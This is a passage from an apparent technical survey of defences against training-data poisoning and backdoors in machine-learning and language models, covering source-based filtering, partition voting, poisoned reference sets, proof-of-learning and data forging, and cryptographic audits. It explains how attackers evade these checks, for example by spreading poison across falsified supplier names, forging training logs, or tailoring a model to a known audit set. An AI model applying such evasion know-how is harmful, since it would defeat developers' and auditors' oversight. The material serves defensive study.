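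However, the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a developer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has none. Kaneko tried getting them with an existing trigger-recovery tool, which worked well for triggers made of one or two strings. When a trigger needed three to eight strings to all be present, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed. The theorem also does not cover attackers who use the secret rule to design the training inputs rather than only their labels.

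### Which poison these methods catch

Content-based detection works best when the poison repeats something that clean data lacks, such as an invented word, an unusual phrase or a mismatch between pictures and captions. Backdoors with one fixed output are also easier to detect, because a scanner can search for that output. These attacks are common in published research, partly because they are easy to build and measure, so average detection rates may overstate how well filters work.

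The methods do badly when each poisoned example would be acceptable on its own, as with the questions sent in by a malicious contributor, the altered files with borrowed antivirus labels, and the short answers in Phantom Transfer. They also do badly when the poison is a tiny share of the data.

Passing a filter is therefore weaker evidence that a dataset is clean than it seems. Suppose 1% of datasets from unknown suppliers are poisoned, half of them crudely and half subtly, and a filter catches every crude case and no subtle one. A dataset that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. Most of these filters are public, so attackers can run them on their own data before sending it. If all attackers did so and sent only data that passed, passing the filter would not make a dataset any less likely to be poisoned.

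## Using recorded origin to find poison, and what a false origin does to it

A filter that looks at examples one at a time can miss poison that looks ordinary. A developer who knows where each example came from can instead judge all the examples from one source together. This helps because an attacker usually controls only some sources. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) built a filter on this idea in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Their main example was a sensor network in which an attacker might take over only a few devices.

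The developer first chooses a field of the provenance record, such as the device or the user account, and groups the untrusted examples by it. The method also needs a *clean reference set*, a small set of examples that the developer believes to be unpoisoned. For each group, the developer then does the following:

1. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the group.
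2. Test both models on the reference set.
3. Drop the group permanently if the model trained without it does better.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, makes this comparison for individual examples. One example rarely changes a model enough to measure, but all the examples from one attacker together may. Grouping examples by source also reduces computation, because the developer retrains the model for each source rather than each example.

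### Ten sources and 100 poisoned examples

Suppose the company with the spam filter buys 10,000 labelled messages, 1,000 from each of ten mail providers. A spammer runs one of the providers and has labelled 100 advertisements as ordinary mail. Together, these 100 messages lower the filter's accuracy by 5 percentage points, so it misclassifies ten more messages in a reference set of 200.

If the records are true, all 100 advertisements are in one group. The company drops that group, and the filter gets the ten messages right again. The only loss is 900 honest examples.

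Now suppose the spammer can edit the source field before the company groups the messages. The spammer swaps the recorded sources of 90 advertisements with those of 90 honest messages, ten from each of the other providers. Every group still has 1,000 messages, but each now contains ten advertisements, so removing any one group leaves 90 advertisements.

| | True records | False records |
|---|---|---|
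| Poisoned examples in each group | 100 in one, none in the others | 10 in every group |
| Poison left after dropping one group | None, if it is the right group | 90 |
| Gain on 200 reference messages | 10 messages | About 1 message |
| Groups to drop to remove all the poison | 1 | 10 |

The third row assumes that the damage is proportional to the number of poisoned examples. A gain of one message could easily be chance, since training the same model twice can produce a difference that size. With a much larger reference set, the company could measure the gain reliably, but it would find about the same gain for every group, so it would have to throw away the whole dataset to remove the poison.

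For some attacks, the remaining 90 poisoned examples would do nearly as much harm as the original 100. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The false records defeat the filter because they spread the poison across several providers. If the spammer had recorded all 100 advertisements under one honest provider's name, the filter would still have removed them. But the company would also have dropped that provider's genuine messages and blamed the wrong business, which a spammer might want for other reasons.

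### How well grouping works when the records are true

Baracaldo and colleagues tested their filter on two small classification tasks. In the first, each compromised device sent only poisoned examples and each honest device sent only good ones. The table shows the model's accuracy when every device contributed 50 examples. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Devices compromised | No defence | After the filter | With all poison removed |
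|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

In the first row, the filter made the model slightly worse, probably because it dropped honest devices and lost 50 good examples with each one. The high figure at 50% is hard to explain, and the filter no longer helped at 50% when each device had 100 examples. Overall, the method recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not reliably.

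The filter also needed a lot of trusted data for such small tasks. On the first task, it did not help until the reference set had at least 120 examples, and it came close to perfect detection at about 280. On the second task, telling handwritten fours from zeros, 90 trusted examples were enough for a large improvement, but the whole training set had only 120.

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for developers with no trusted data. It randomly assigns half of each source's examples to training and half to testing. To evaluate a source, the developer removes its examples from both halves, so that an attacker's test examples cannot affect the evaluation of their training examples. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training half alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned test examples counted the poisoned model's errors as correct. Removing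 it from both halves raised measured accuracy to 93%. This version relies on the source field for both removals. In the example with false records, about 45 mislabelled advertisements would remain in the test half whichever source the company left out.

Both attacks in these experiments were meant to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor barely affects scores on clean data, so this filter would not detect backdoors well even with perfect records. Accurate records would help more after someone had found a poisoned example by other means. The company could then remove the other 99 by removing one source, but with the false records it would remove only nine more.

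A contributor might also try to look useful. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) considers participants in shared training who manipulate the measure of their contribution while keeping the joint model working well. Such participants would have reason to target a filter that keeps whichever sources seem to help.

Eight years after the original experiments, *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) still listed filtering by source, combined with provenance tracking, as a promising direction, not an established solution. The two difficulties it names are making sure the trusted sources are reliable and finding enough good data among them. Retraining is another difficulty, because a corpus assembled from 1,000 datasets would need about 1,000 additional training runs, which no developer of a large language model could afford. Developers would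 have to test the sources on much smaller models and hope the results carried over.

### Checking the source before training

Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can fabricate the records. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system meant to make the records more secure. VAMP uses signed manifests much like C2PA's. The developer checks them before training and can check them again batch by batch during training. A public ledger records the order in which manifests appeared.

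Such a check would stop the spammer from editing the source field after the other nine providers had signed their messages, but not from signing as ten providers. VAMP accepts certificates from any standard certificate authority, so a person who sets up ten companies can probably get ten valid identities. Stokes and colleagues also assume that the certificate authorities and the service are secure. They expect signers to be fairly easy to identify, because there are far fewer datasets than photographs and videos online. The signers of well-known datasets may be easy to identify, but a developer who buys from many small suppliers won't recognise most of the names.

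Whether ten names belong to ten separate parties can determine whether learning succeeds. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of attacker. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of a single pool of data, there are problems on which no learning method can get close to the lowest possible error, even with unlimited data. If the attacker can instead corrupt a fixed fraction of the *sources*, learning can still succeed, however badly those sources behave. Correctly grouping data by source therefore gives the developer an advantage that more data cannot replace. False records remove that advantage in the ten-source example, because they put some of the attacker's data in every group.

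### Separate models that vote

A developer can also limit each source's influence without deciding which sources are malicious. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k non-overlapping parts and trains a separate model on each. All k models vote on how to classify a new input, and the most common answer is used. Each example an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

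Suppose there are 51 models, and 33 of them label a message as spam while 18 label it as ordinary mail. An attacker who corrupts one part can at most move one vote from the first answer to the second, which narrows the gap by two. The number of corrupted parts that cannot change the answer is therefore

(33 − 18) / 2 = 7.5, rounded down to 7

If seven parts are corrupted, the vote is at worst 26 to 25, but an eighth could make it 25 to 26. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled the models without poisoning.

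Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by computing a number from its content. For an image, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. They don't use provenance records, so false records have no effect, but the guarantee covers only seven added *examples*. If an attacker added 250 poisoned messages, they would probably be spread across all 51 parts, with about five in each. Five may be too few to corrupt a model and change its vote, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

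Their guarantees vary widely by dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the answers for at least half the test images were guaranteed not to change even with more than 500 images added to the training data. On CIFAR-10, that guarantee covered only nine added images. Tran and colleagues needed just 250 corrupted images for an effective backdoor on CIFAR-10, which is still far more than the guarantee covers.

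A developer could strengthen the guarantee by giving each source its own part. If the records are true, a supplier can affect only one vote, however many poisoned examples it sends.

| How the developer divides the data | What cannot overturn a 33–18 vote | Effect of false origins |
|---|---|---|
| By the content of each example | Up to 7 added examples | None |
| By true source | Up to 7 malicious suppliers, each with unlimited poison | Not applicable |
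| By recorded source | Up to 7 corrupted names | One attacker with 8 names can overturn the vote |

The guarantee in the last row is mathematically sound, but it is about the number of supplier names, and the developer wants to know how many people are behind them. An attacker could invent several names but may not have to. If eight honest suppliers all copied the same poisoned file from an upstream dataset, eight parts would contain it.

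Dividing by source also has a practical drawback. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proposes a related scheme, which keeps each source's data in its own "sandbox" and combines what the model learns from each so as to limit the influence of malicious sources. It notes that honest sources can differ from one another, especially for language models. Fifty-one models trained on 51 different kinds of text would disagree more often, making votes closer and the guarantees weaker.

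Later research has improved the method only gradually. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by training several models on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, voting over parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. But a model trained on one part in 51 has much less data to learn from. Voting also works better for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, than for chatbots, which write whole paragraphs.

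### The reference set needs a source too

Baracaldo's filter and many others compare untrusted data with a reference set of examples that the developer believes to be clean. That belief usually rests on where the examples came from, so it is a provenance claim and can be false. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences with some poison in the reference set.

| Defence | Poison in the reference set | With a clean set | With the poisoned set |
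|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Finds 99.95% of them | Finds 3.11% |
| MNTD, which recognises poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | Ranks a poisoned model above a clean one 99.92% of the time | 62.78% (guessing gives 50%) |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
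| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Model is 91.18% accurate | 81.84% |

Only the I-BAU result strictly fits Zeng and colleagues' summary of a dramatic decline with less than 1% poison in the reference set. Two other defences failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. With 20% of its reference set mislabelled, MW-Net was still more accurate than a model with no defence, which scored 69.99%. But a single bad image made the Frequency Detector almost useless.

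Having people inspect the reference set may not help. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The experts caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, but missed more than 86% when the attacker had changed only the pictures. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. When only the pictures had been changed, those rates would leave about 86 poisoned images and 818 clean ones, so 9.5% of the remaining images would be poisoned, barely down from 10%.

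The risk of poison in the reference set depends on how the developer chooses the set. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of including some of the poison. If 250 documents in a corpus of 260 million are poisoned, the chance is about 0.01%. The danger in a large corpus is an attacker who knows which source the developer trusts and poisons it.

Zeng and colleagues propose a way to find clean examples without relying on their source. Their program, Meta-Sift, looks for a split of the dataset such that a model trained on one side does badly on the other. Poisoned examples differ from clean ones, so they should end up together on the smaller side. The program then picks the examples that most clearly belong on the larger side. The sets it chose contained no poison under a wide range of attacks. However, Meta-Sift assumes that less than half of the data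 is poisoned, which would not hold if a supplier's whole dataset were malicious, as in the main Phantom Transfer experiments.

Even a reference set that nobody has deliberately contaminated may not be enough. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports that existing defences fail when several attackers poison the same dataset, which could easily happen with data from the web. Its method, BaDLoss, tracks how quickly a model learns each example and removes those that behave differently from a small set of known clean examples. BaDLoss worked against several simultaneous attacks, but it still needs the clean set.

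### Using examples of the poison itself

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a much smaller reference set that includes known poison. In their main experiments, it has 20 images verified as clean, two from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two verified as poisoned. The program measures how similar two images are by comparing their embeddings, which come from a network trained on a separate dataset. Each unverified image i then gets the score

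score(i) = (sum of exp(τ × similarity) over the verified poison) / (the same sum over all verified images)

where τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes any image with a score of at least 0.5. For example, suppose that τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to every clean one. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.8, the score would be 0.27 and the image would stay.

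Han and colleagues first tested attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without any trigger. Each attack placed 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, and SAGE found at least 480 of them on average in every setting. The attacks had succeeded in between 15% and 100% of trials before SAGE was applied, and succeeded in at most 5% afterward. SAGE discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and a third to a half of the discarded images were clean.

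Backdoors were harder to remove. Four of them had worked about 90% to 94% of the time, and SAGE cut this to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate there fell from 30% to 10%, but this was only a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials.

The class balance of the clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE removed roughly 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took the same number of examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random.

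SAGE does not need a large, pure reference set, but it does need two confirmed poisoned images from the attack in progress. With 1% of the data poisoned, a developer would have to examine about 200 random images to come across two poisoned ones, and would have to recognise both. Experts who miss 86% would need to look at about 1,400. Investigators who have already caught an attacker could supply examples much more easily, and could use a true record of the attacker's other contributions to decide where to look. The method also assumes that the other poisoned images resemble the confirmed ones, so an attacker could vary them, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues did not test the method against varied images, or test what happens if one of the 20 "clean" images is poisoned.

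### Does a false origin cost the attacker anything?

Defenders of origin-based methods can reply that attackers who need many names must spend money or time to get them. Limiting each supplier's contribution increases the number of names they need. If the limit is ten documents, an attacker with 250 documents needs 25 names.

How much this hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to get a new name. Hugging Face accounts are free and anyone can invent an author in Git, so 25 names are easy to get there. If the developer accepts only suppliers that have signed a contract and delivered good work for a year, 25 names would be beyond most attackers. Identity checks fall somewhere in between, because people sell verified accounts. Strict requirements also exclude honest newcomers, which a developer short of data may not want.

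On the open web, an attacker can use other people's names without falsifying any record. Graf and colleagues studied a wide variety of websites because earlier work had concentrated on a few sources that supply a small part of the training data. A comment posted on a newspaper's site comes from that site's address, so an attacker who posts on thousands of sites spreads the poison over thousands of true origins. Grouping by website would then fail, as grouping did with the ten falsified mail providers. Grouping by commenter might work, but a crawler records the page's address, not the author of each comment.

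The reply is weakest when one party writes the records for everyone else. In the ten-source example, the spammer used the other nine names just by changing the source field. The company could make this harder by asking each provider directly for a signed hash of the messages it had sent. The spammer would then have to corrupt nine other businesses, or set up nine that the company would accept.

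## Checking afterwards which data a model was trained on

Suppose the company in the ten-provider example sells its spam filter to a hospital. A few months later, everyone learns that one of the ten providers was a spammer. The company tells the hospital that it dropped that provider before training, and hands over the 9,000 messages from the other nine. The hospital wants to know whether the filter was trained on only those messages. In the earlier cases someone was usually trying to deceive the developer, but here the developer has a reason to lie. A regulator faces the same problem when a developer denies having trained on private records.

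Inspecting the filter won't show which data it was trained on, because a trained model is a long list of numbers, none labelled with its source. Some tests use a model's behaviour to infer whether its training data included a particular record. According to research that Akgül and colleagues cite, these tests can't reliably confirm or rule this out, particularly for large models. The hospital could train its own filter on the 9,000 messages and compare it with the company's, but the two filters would differ even if the company had told the truth.

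### Keeping a log of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers keep a log while they train. The log contains *checkpoints*, which are copies of all the model's parameters saved at regular intervals. It also lists the examples in each batch, the training settings, and a value computed from the examples so that later changes to them can be detected. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.

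To check the log, the verifier does the following:

1. Test whether the starting parameters look like random numbers of the kind the developer claims to have used. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. Choose some of the intervals between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues choose the largest changes in each pass through the data, where they expected a false log to be easiest to catch.
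3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval and repeat the training steps with the listed examples.
4. Compare the resulting parameters W′ with the next checkpoint in the log, W, and accept the interval if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖W′ − W‖ is the distance between the two lists of parameters, and ε is a small tolerance that the verifier sets in advance.

The first step stops someone from presenting a finished model as a lucky random start. It can detect even a small amount of training. In tests on two image classifiers, the parameters stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps for one and one step for the other.

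A developer with private data can hold back the examples until the verifier asks for them. If the verifier repeats a share f of the steps in each of E passes through the data, the expected share of the dataset that the developer has to reveal is

1 − (1 − f)^E

Jia and colleagues used 200 passes over the training data, so checking 1% of the steps in each pass would reveal about 87% of the data. The same check would reveal only 1% of the data for a language model trained in a single pass.

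### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add up millions of numbers in every training step, and their software often picks the order by running quick speed tests beforehand. An honest verifier who repeats a step exactly as the log describes can therefore get slightly different parameters.

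These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured them on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single training step of one image classifier gave a difference of 0.001, while repeating the whole run with the same starting parameters, batches and settings gave 0.955. The method checks short intervals because a verifier who retrained the entire model would get a result almost as far from the original as an independently trained model.

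Software can be set to use only operations with a fixed order. This cut the whole-run difference to 0.569 for that classifier, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It had no clear effect for a larger classifier. So the verifier sets ε above the rounding differences expected over one interval and well below the distance between unrelated models.

### Two batches with the same update

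Jia and colleagues designed their method to catch a thief who has stolen a finished model and claims to have trained it, but has never seen the real training log. A dishonest developer has that log and only needs to change the list of examples in it. Producing a false but plausible account of which data a model was trained on is called *data forging*.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why falsifying a training log can work. In its example, a user asks a developer to remove their data from a model. To avoid retraining, the developer leaves every checkpoint unchanged and edits the log so that the user's data no longer appears in it.

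The trick relies on averaging. In each step, the computer works out a *gradient* for every example in the batch. An example's gradient indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example. The computer then changes the parameters according to the average of these gradients. Suppose a model predicts delivery times as w minutes per kilometre, and w is currently 5. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and true times, the gradient for a delivery of x kilometres that took y minutes is (5x − y) × x.

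| Batch | Distance | True time | Predicted time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 km | 3 min | 5 min | 2 |
| A | 2 km | 7 min | 10 min | 6 |
| B | 2 km | 8 min | 10 min | 4 |
| B | 4 km | 19 min | 20 min | 4 |

Both batches have an average gradient of 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, either one changes w from 5 to 4.6. A developer who trained on batch A could list batch B in the log, and a verifier who repeated the step with batch B would get exactly the recorded result.

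This example has one parameter, so a match is easy to find. A real model has at least thousands, and a substitute batch has to match the average gradient for all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues settled for a near match, drawing many batches from the rest of the data and keeping the one whose update came closest to the original. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the distance was less than 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000 images. Larger batches make forging easier because the averages of two large random samples tend to be close. The researchers proved that a developer who could keep drawing new data and use batches of any size could get the distance below any tolerance above zero.

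They concluded that a series of checkpoints alone can never show that a developer did *not* use some piece of data. They did not present this as an attack on proof of learning in its original role, since a thief has no real log to edit.

### False logs that passed the check

Proof of learning soon proved vulnerable in its original role too. Zhang and colleagues produced false logs that passed verification, but their attack required the attacker to choose how often to save checkpoints, which is the verifier's decision. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the method's inventors, removed that requirement in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

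The false logs passed the original check, and producing them took a small fraction of the computation needed for training. One attack exploited the check's fixed tolerance, which is too loose when the recorded changes are small, and it worked even against a verifier who repeated every step. Another exploited the verifier's predictable choice of which steps to repeat.

The worst finding for someone trying to learn what a model was trained on is that such a log can list arbitrary data. The researchers were considering a thief, but a developer could presumably use the same weaknesses to claim to have used almost any training set.

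Fang and colleagues also tested a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the recorded change. It stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop future attacks. A proof would require a better understanding of two open problems: how rounding errors affect training, and whether someone who knows a model's final parameters can fabricate a training record leading to them with less computation.

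### Comparing forgeries with rounding errors

Thudi and colleagues reported small forging errors, but whether an error is small depends on the size of the errors honest developers get when they repeat their own training. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four models on tables, images and text, repeated the recorded steps ten times, and noted the largest difference from the record. These are the approximate results for the handwritten-digit network with batches of 100.

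| How the verifier repeated the steps | Largest honest difference |
|---|---|
| Same type of graphics processor, usual settings | 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type, usual settings | 10⁻⁷ |
| Same type, fixed order of operations | 0 |
| Different type, fixed order of operations | 10⁻⁶ |

They then ran the published forging attacks on the same models. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences in the two more precise number formats tested. In bfloat16, a less precise format that developers often use for large models because it is faster, the error was still at least 100 times larger. A verifier who had measured the honest differences would easily catch a developer who tried to swap one whole dataset for another.

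Replacing a single example is easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same and makes up most of the average. With bfloat16 numbers and one example in 100 replaced, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest difference and at most about ten times as large. In standard precision with one example in 2,000 replaced, it was from about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large. The error was larger when the model was still doing badly on the example, because the example then had a large gradient and was hard to replace. The developer also has to forge every step in which the example appeared, including the early ones, when the model does badly on almost everything.

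The remaining threat is therefore a developer who wants to hide a few examples, and a few can be enough for a backdoor. Suppose a developer wants to remove 250 poisoned documents from the log of a language model that read its data once, with each document in a different batch. If a verifier repeats a random 1% of the steps, the chance of including at least one forged step is

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92

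The verifier would probably check a forged step, but would recognise it only if its error exceeded the tolerance. Documents full of random text, like those in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, might be hard to replace because a model never learns to predict them. Poison that reads like ordinary prose would probably be easier to replace. Nobody knows what would happen with a large language model, since the largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters.

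Choosing ε is also hard when the verifier and the developer have different hardware. A verifier who measured honest differences of 10⁻⁸ on one type of processor and used that as the limit would reject an honest developer whose hardware produced differences of 10⁻⁶. Raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ would match the lowest forging error that Thudi and colleagues reported, although the same attack did much worse in the whole-batch tests by Suliman and colleagues.

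Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no difference at all, and proved that the existing forging methods could not meet that standard. The standard works if the verifier has the same hardware, software and random numbers as the developer. Suliman and colleagues think it may suit high-stakes cases such as medical models but is unrealistic as a general rule. They also looked for ways to forge a batch exactly. For simple networks this means solving a set of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions, but few of them are valid data. A forged picture, for example, needs pixel values between 0 and 255. They suspect that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

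A developer could remove much of the doubt by publishing hashes of the data before training, because it could not then add substitutes from outside the declared dataset. It could still search within that dataset for batches that imitate the ones it really used, as Thudi and colleagues did, so the hashes also have to fix which examples go into which batch. If the developer publishes everything only after training, it can forge the log before hashing it.

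### Committing before seeing the test

The same question of timing affects audits of a finished model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) examines audits in which the developer keeps both the model and its training data secret. These audits use two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, so the developer can't swap the file later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With both, a developer can prove that the committed model classifies 99% of the auditor's test examples correctly and that it was trained correctly on the committed data.

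In one of the study's examples, an insurer uses a model to decide claims and saves money whenever the model denies one. An auditor sends the insurer a set of test claims with the right answers. If the insurer sees these before it commits to a model, it can build a training set that teaches the model to decide the test claims correctly and deny nearly everything else. It then trains the model honestly on that data. Every cryptographic check succeeds because the model came from the committed data and gets the test claims right. Luck and colleagues call this data forging as well, although the insurer manipulated the data itself and gave a true account of what it trained on.

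In the researchers' experiments, a model could score over 99% on the audit set and less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. The attacks on audits of accuracy and of fairness between groups required knowing only a small part of the audit set. The researchers also proved that a developer can make the training and audit data look alike under several common statistical tests, so comparing the two sets this way would not reliably expose the attack.

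If the insurer has to commit to a model before the auditor draws new claims, it can't tailor the model to them. If the auditor draws 20 at random, a model that is right 30% of the time would get them all right with probability 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. The auditor needs new claims for every audit, because an insurer that has seen the old ones could train its next model on them.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published audit methods. They judged three resistant to the attack and three vulnerable. The papers on the other three described their protocols in too little detail to tell, but indicated that auditors would use public datasets, which a developer could study beforehand. The researchers add that in practice, when one company audits another's model, the developer usually receives the test data and nothing forces it to finish the model first.

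One of their attacks works regardless of the order. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. If a developer copies someone's record into the training data many times, the noise is too weak to hide that person. The developer can still prove that it followed the training procedure correctly, because the proof doesn't cover the procedure's assumption that each person appears only once.

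Even a sound audit of accuracy would miss most backdoors, for the same reason that ordinary tests do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

Thudi and colleagues suggested that developers prove the training computation itself. Akgül and colleagues describe a system that does this for fine-tuning. The developer commits to a dataset with a hash tree, and the system proves that the released model was produced by running a declared training program on the committed data, starting from a public model. It also proves that the program chose its batches by the declared rule. The verifier doesn't need to see the examples, and in one mode doesn't learn which of them went into each batch.

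The developer produces a proof for every training step, and the system combines these into one short proof for the whole run. It uses fixed-point arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine, so a verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding differences. A substitute batch that nearly reproduces an update should therefore fail. Fixed-point numbers and simplified versions of some functions make the model slightly worse. Akgül and colleagues report that its perplexity rose by 2% to 3%.

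They report these costs:

| | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Producing the proof for one step | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| Size of the final proof | About 4 to 6 MB |
| Checking the final proof | Less than 0.2 seconds |

At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to three and a half days, which many companies could accept for an important model. The hospital could then check the result almost instantly. But these figures are for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the smaller addition tested (rank 8) has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many.

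Proving that a large model was trained from scratch on particular data would take far too long at these speeds. The times are for 2,048 tokens. If each step covered that many, a run of 260 billion tokens would need about 127 million proofs, which would take 68 years at the faster rate. The much larger number of parameters would add to that. A developer could divide the work among many machines but would still have to pay for it. Attestations from trusted hardware are cheaper, if the verifier is willing to trust the chip.

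The paper is a preprint, and its survey of earlier research covers unrelated subjects such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals. Other researchers should reproduce the costs before anyone relies on them for planning.

### Poisoned data with a valid proof

Such a system proves that running a given training program on a starting model and a committed dataset produces the final model. A developer can prove this as easily for poisoned data as for clean data, because training on a poisoned example is the same calculation as training on any other. If a supplier slipped 100 poisoned examples into the dataset before the developer committed to it, the proof would show that the model was trained on the dataset with those examples included. If the public starting model already had a backdoor, the proof would still show that the developer fine-tuned it correctly.

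The proof can't show where the data came from either. The manifest that Akgül and colleagues propose stops the developer from rewriting the list of sources afterwards, but the calculation doesn't check whether the entries are correct. The system can also limit how much of the training data each source supplies, and the researchers report no violations. But the limit applies to the recorded source, so the spammer who spread advertisements over ten providers' names would stay within all ten limits.

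A proof that the developer used the declared data becomes more useful once someone has found the poison. Suppose the university discovers a poisoned file in release 3 of its forum questions and publishes the file's hash. A developer can use its hash tree to show whether that file was in the committed dataset. Showing that the file is present takes only its sibling hashes. If the developer sorted the files by hash when building the tree, it can show that the file is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. A buyer could get an answer in seconds without seeing the rest of the data, but this works only for exact copies of the poisoned file.
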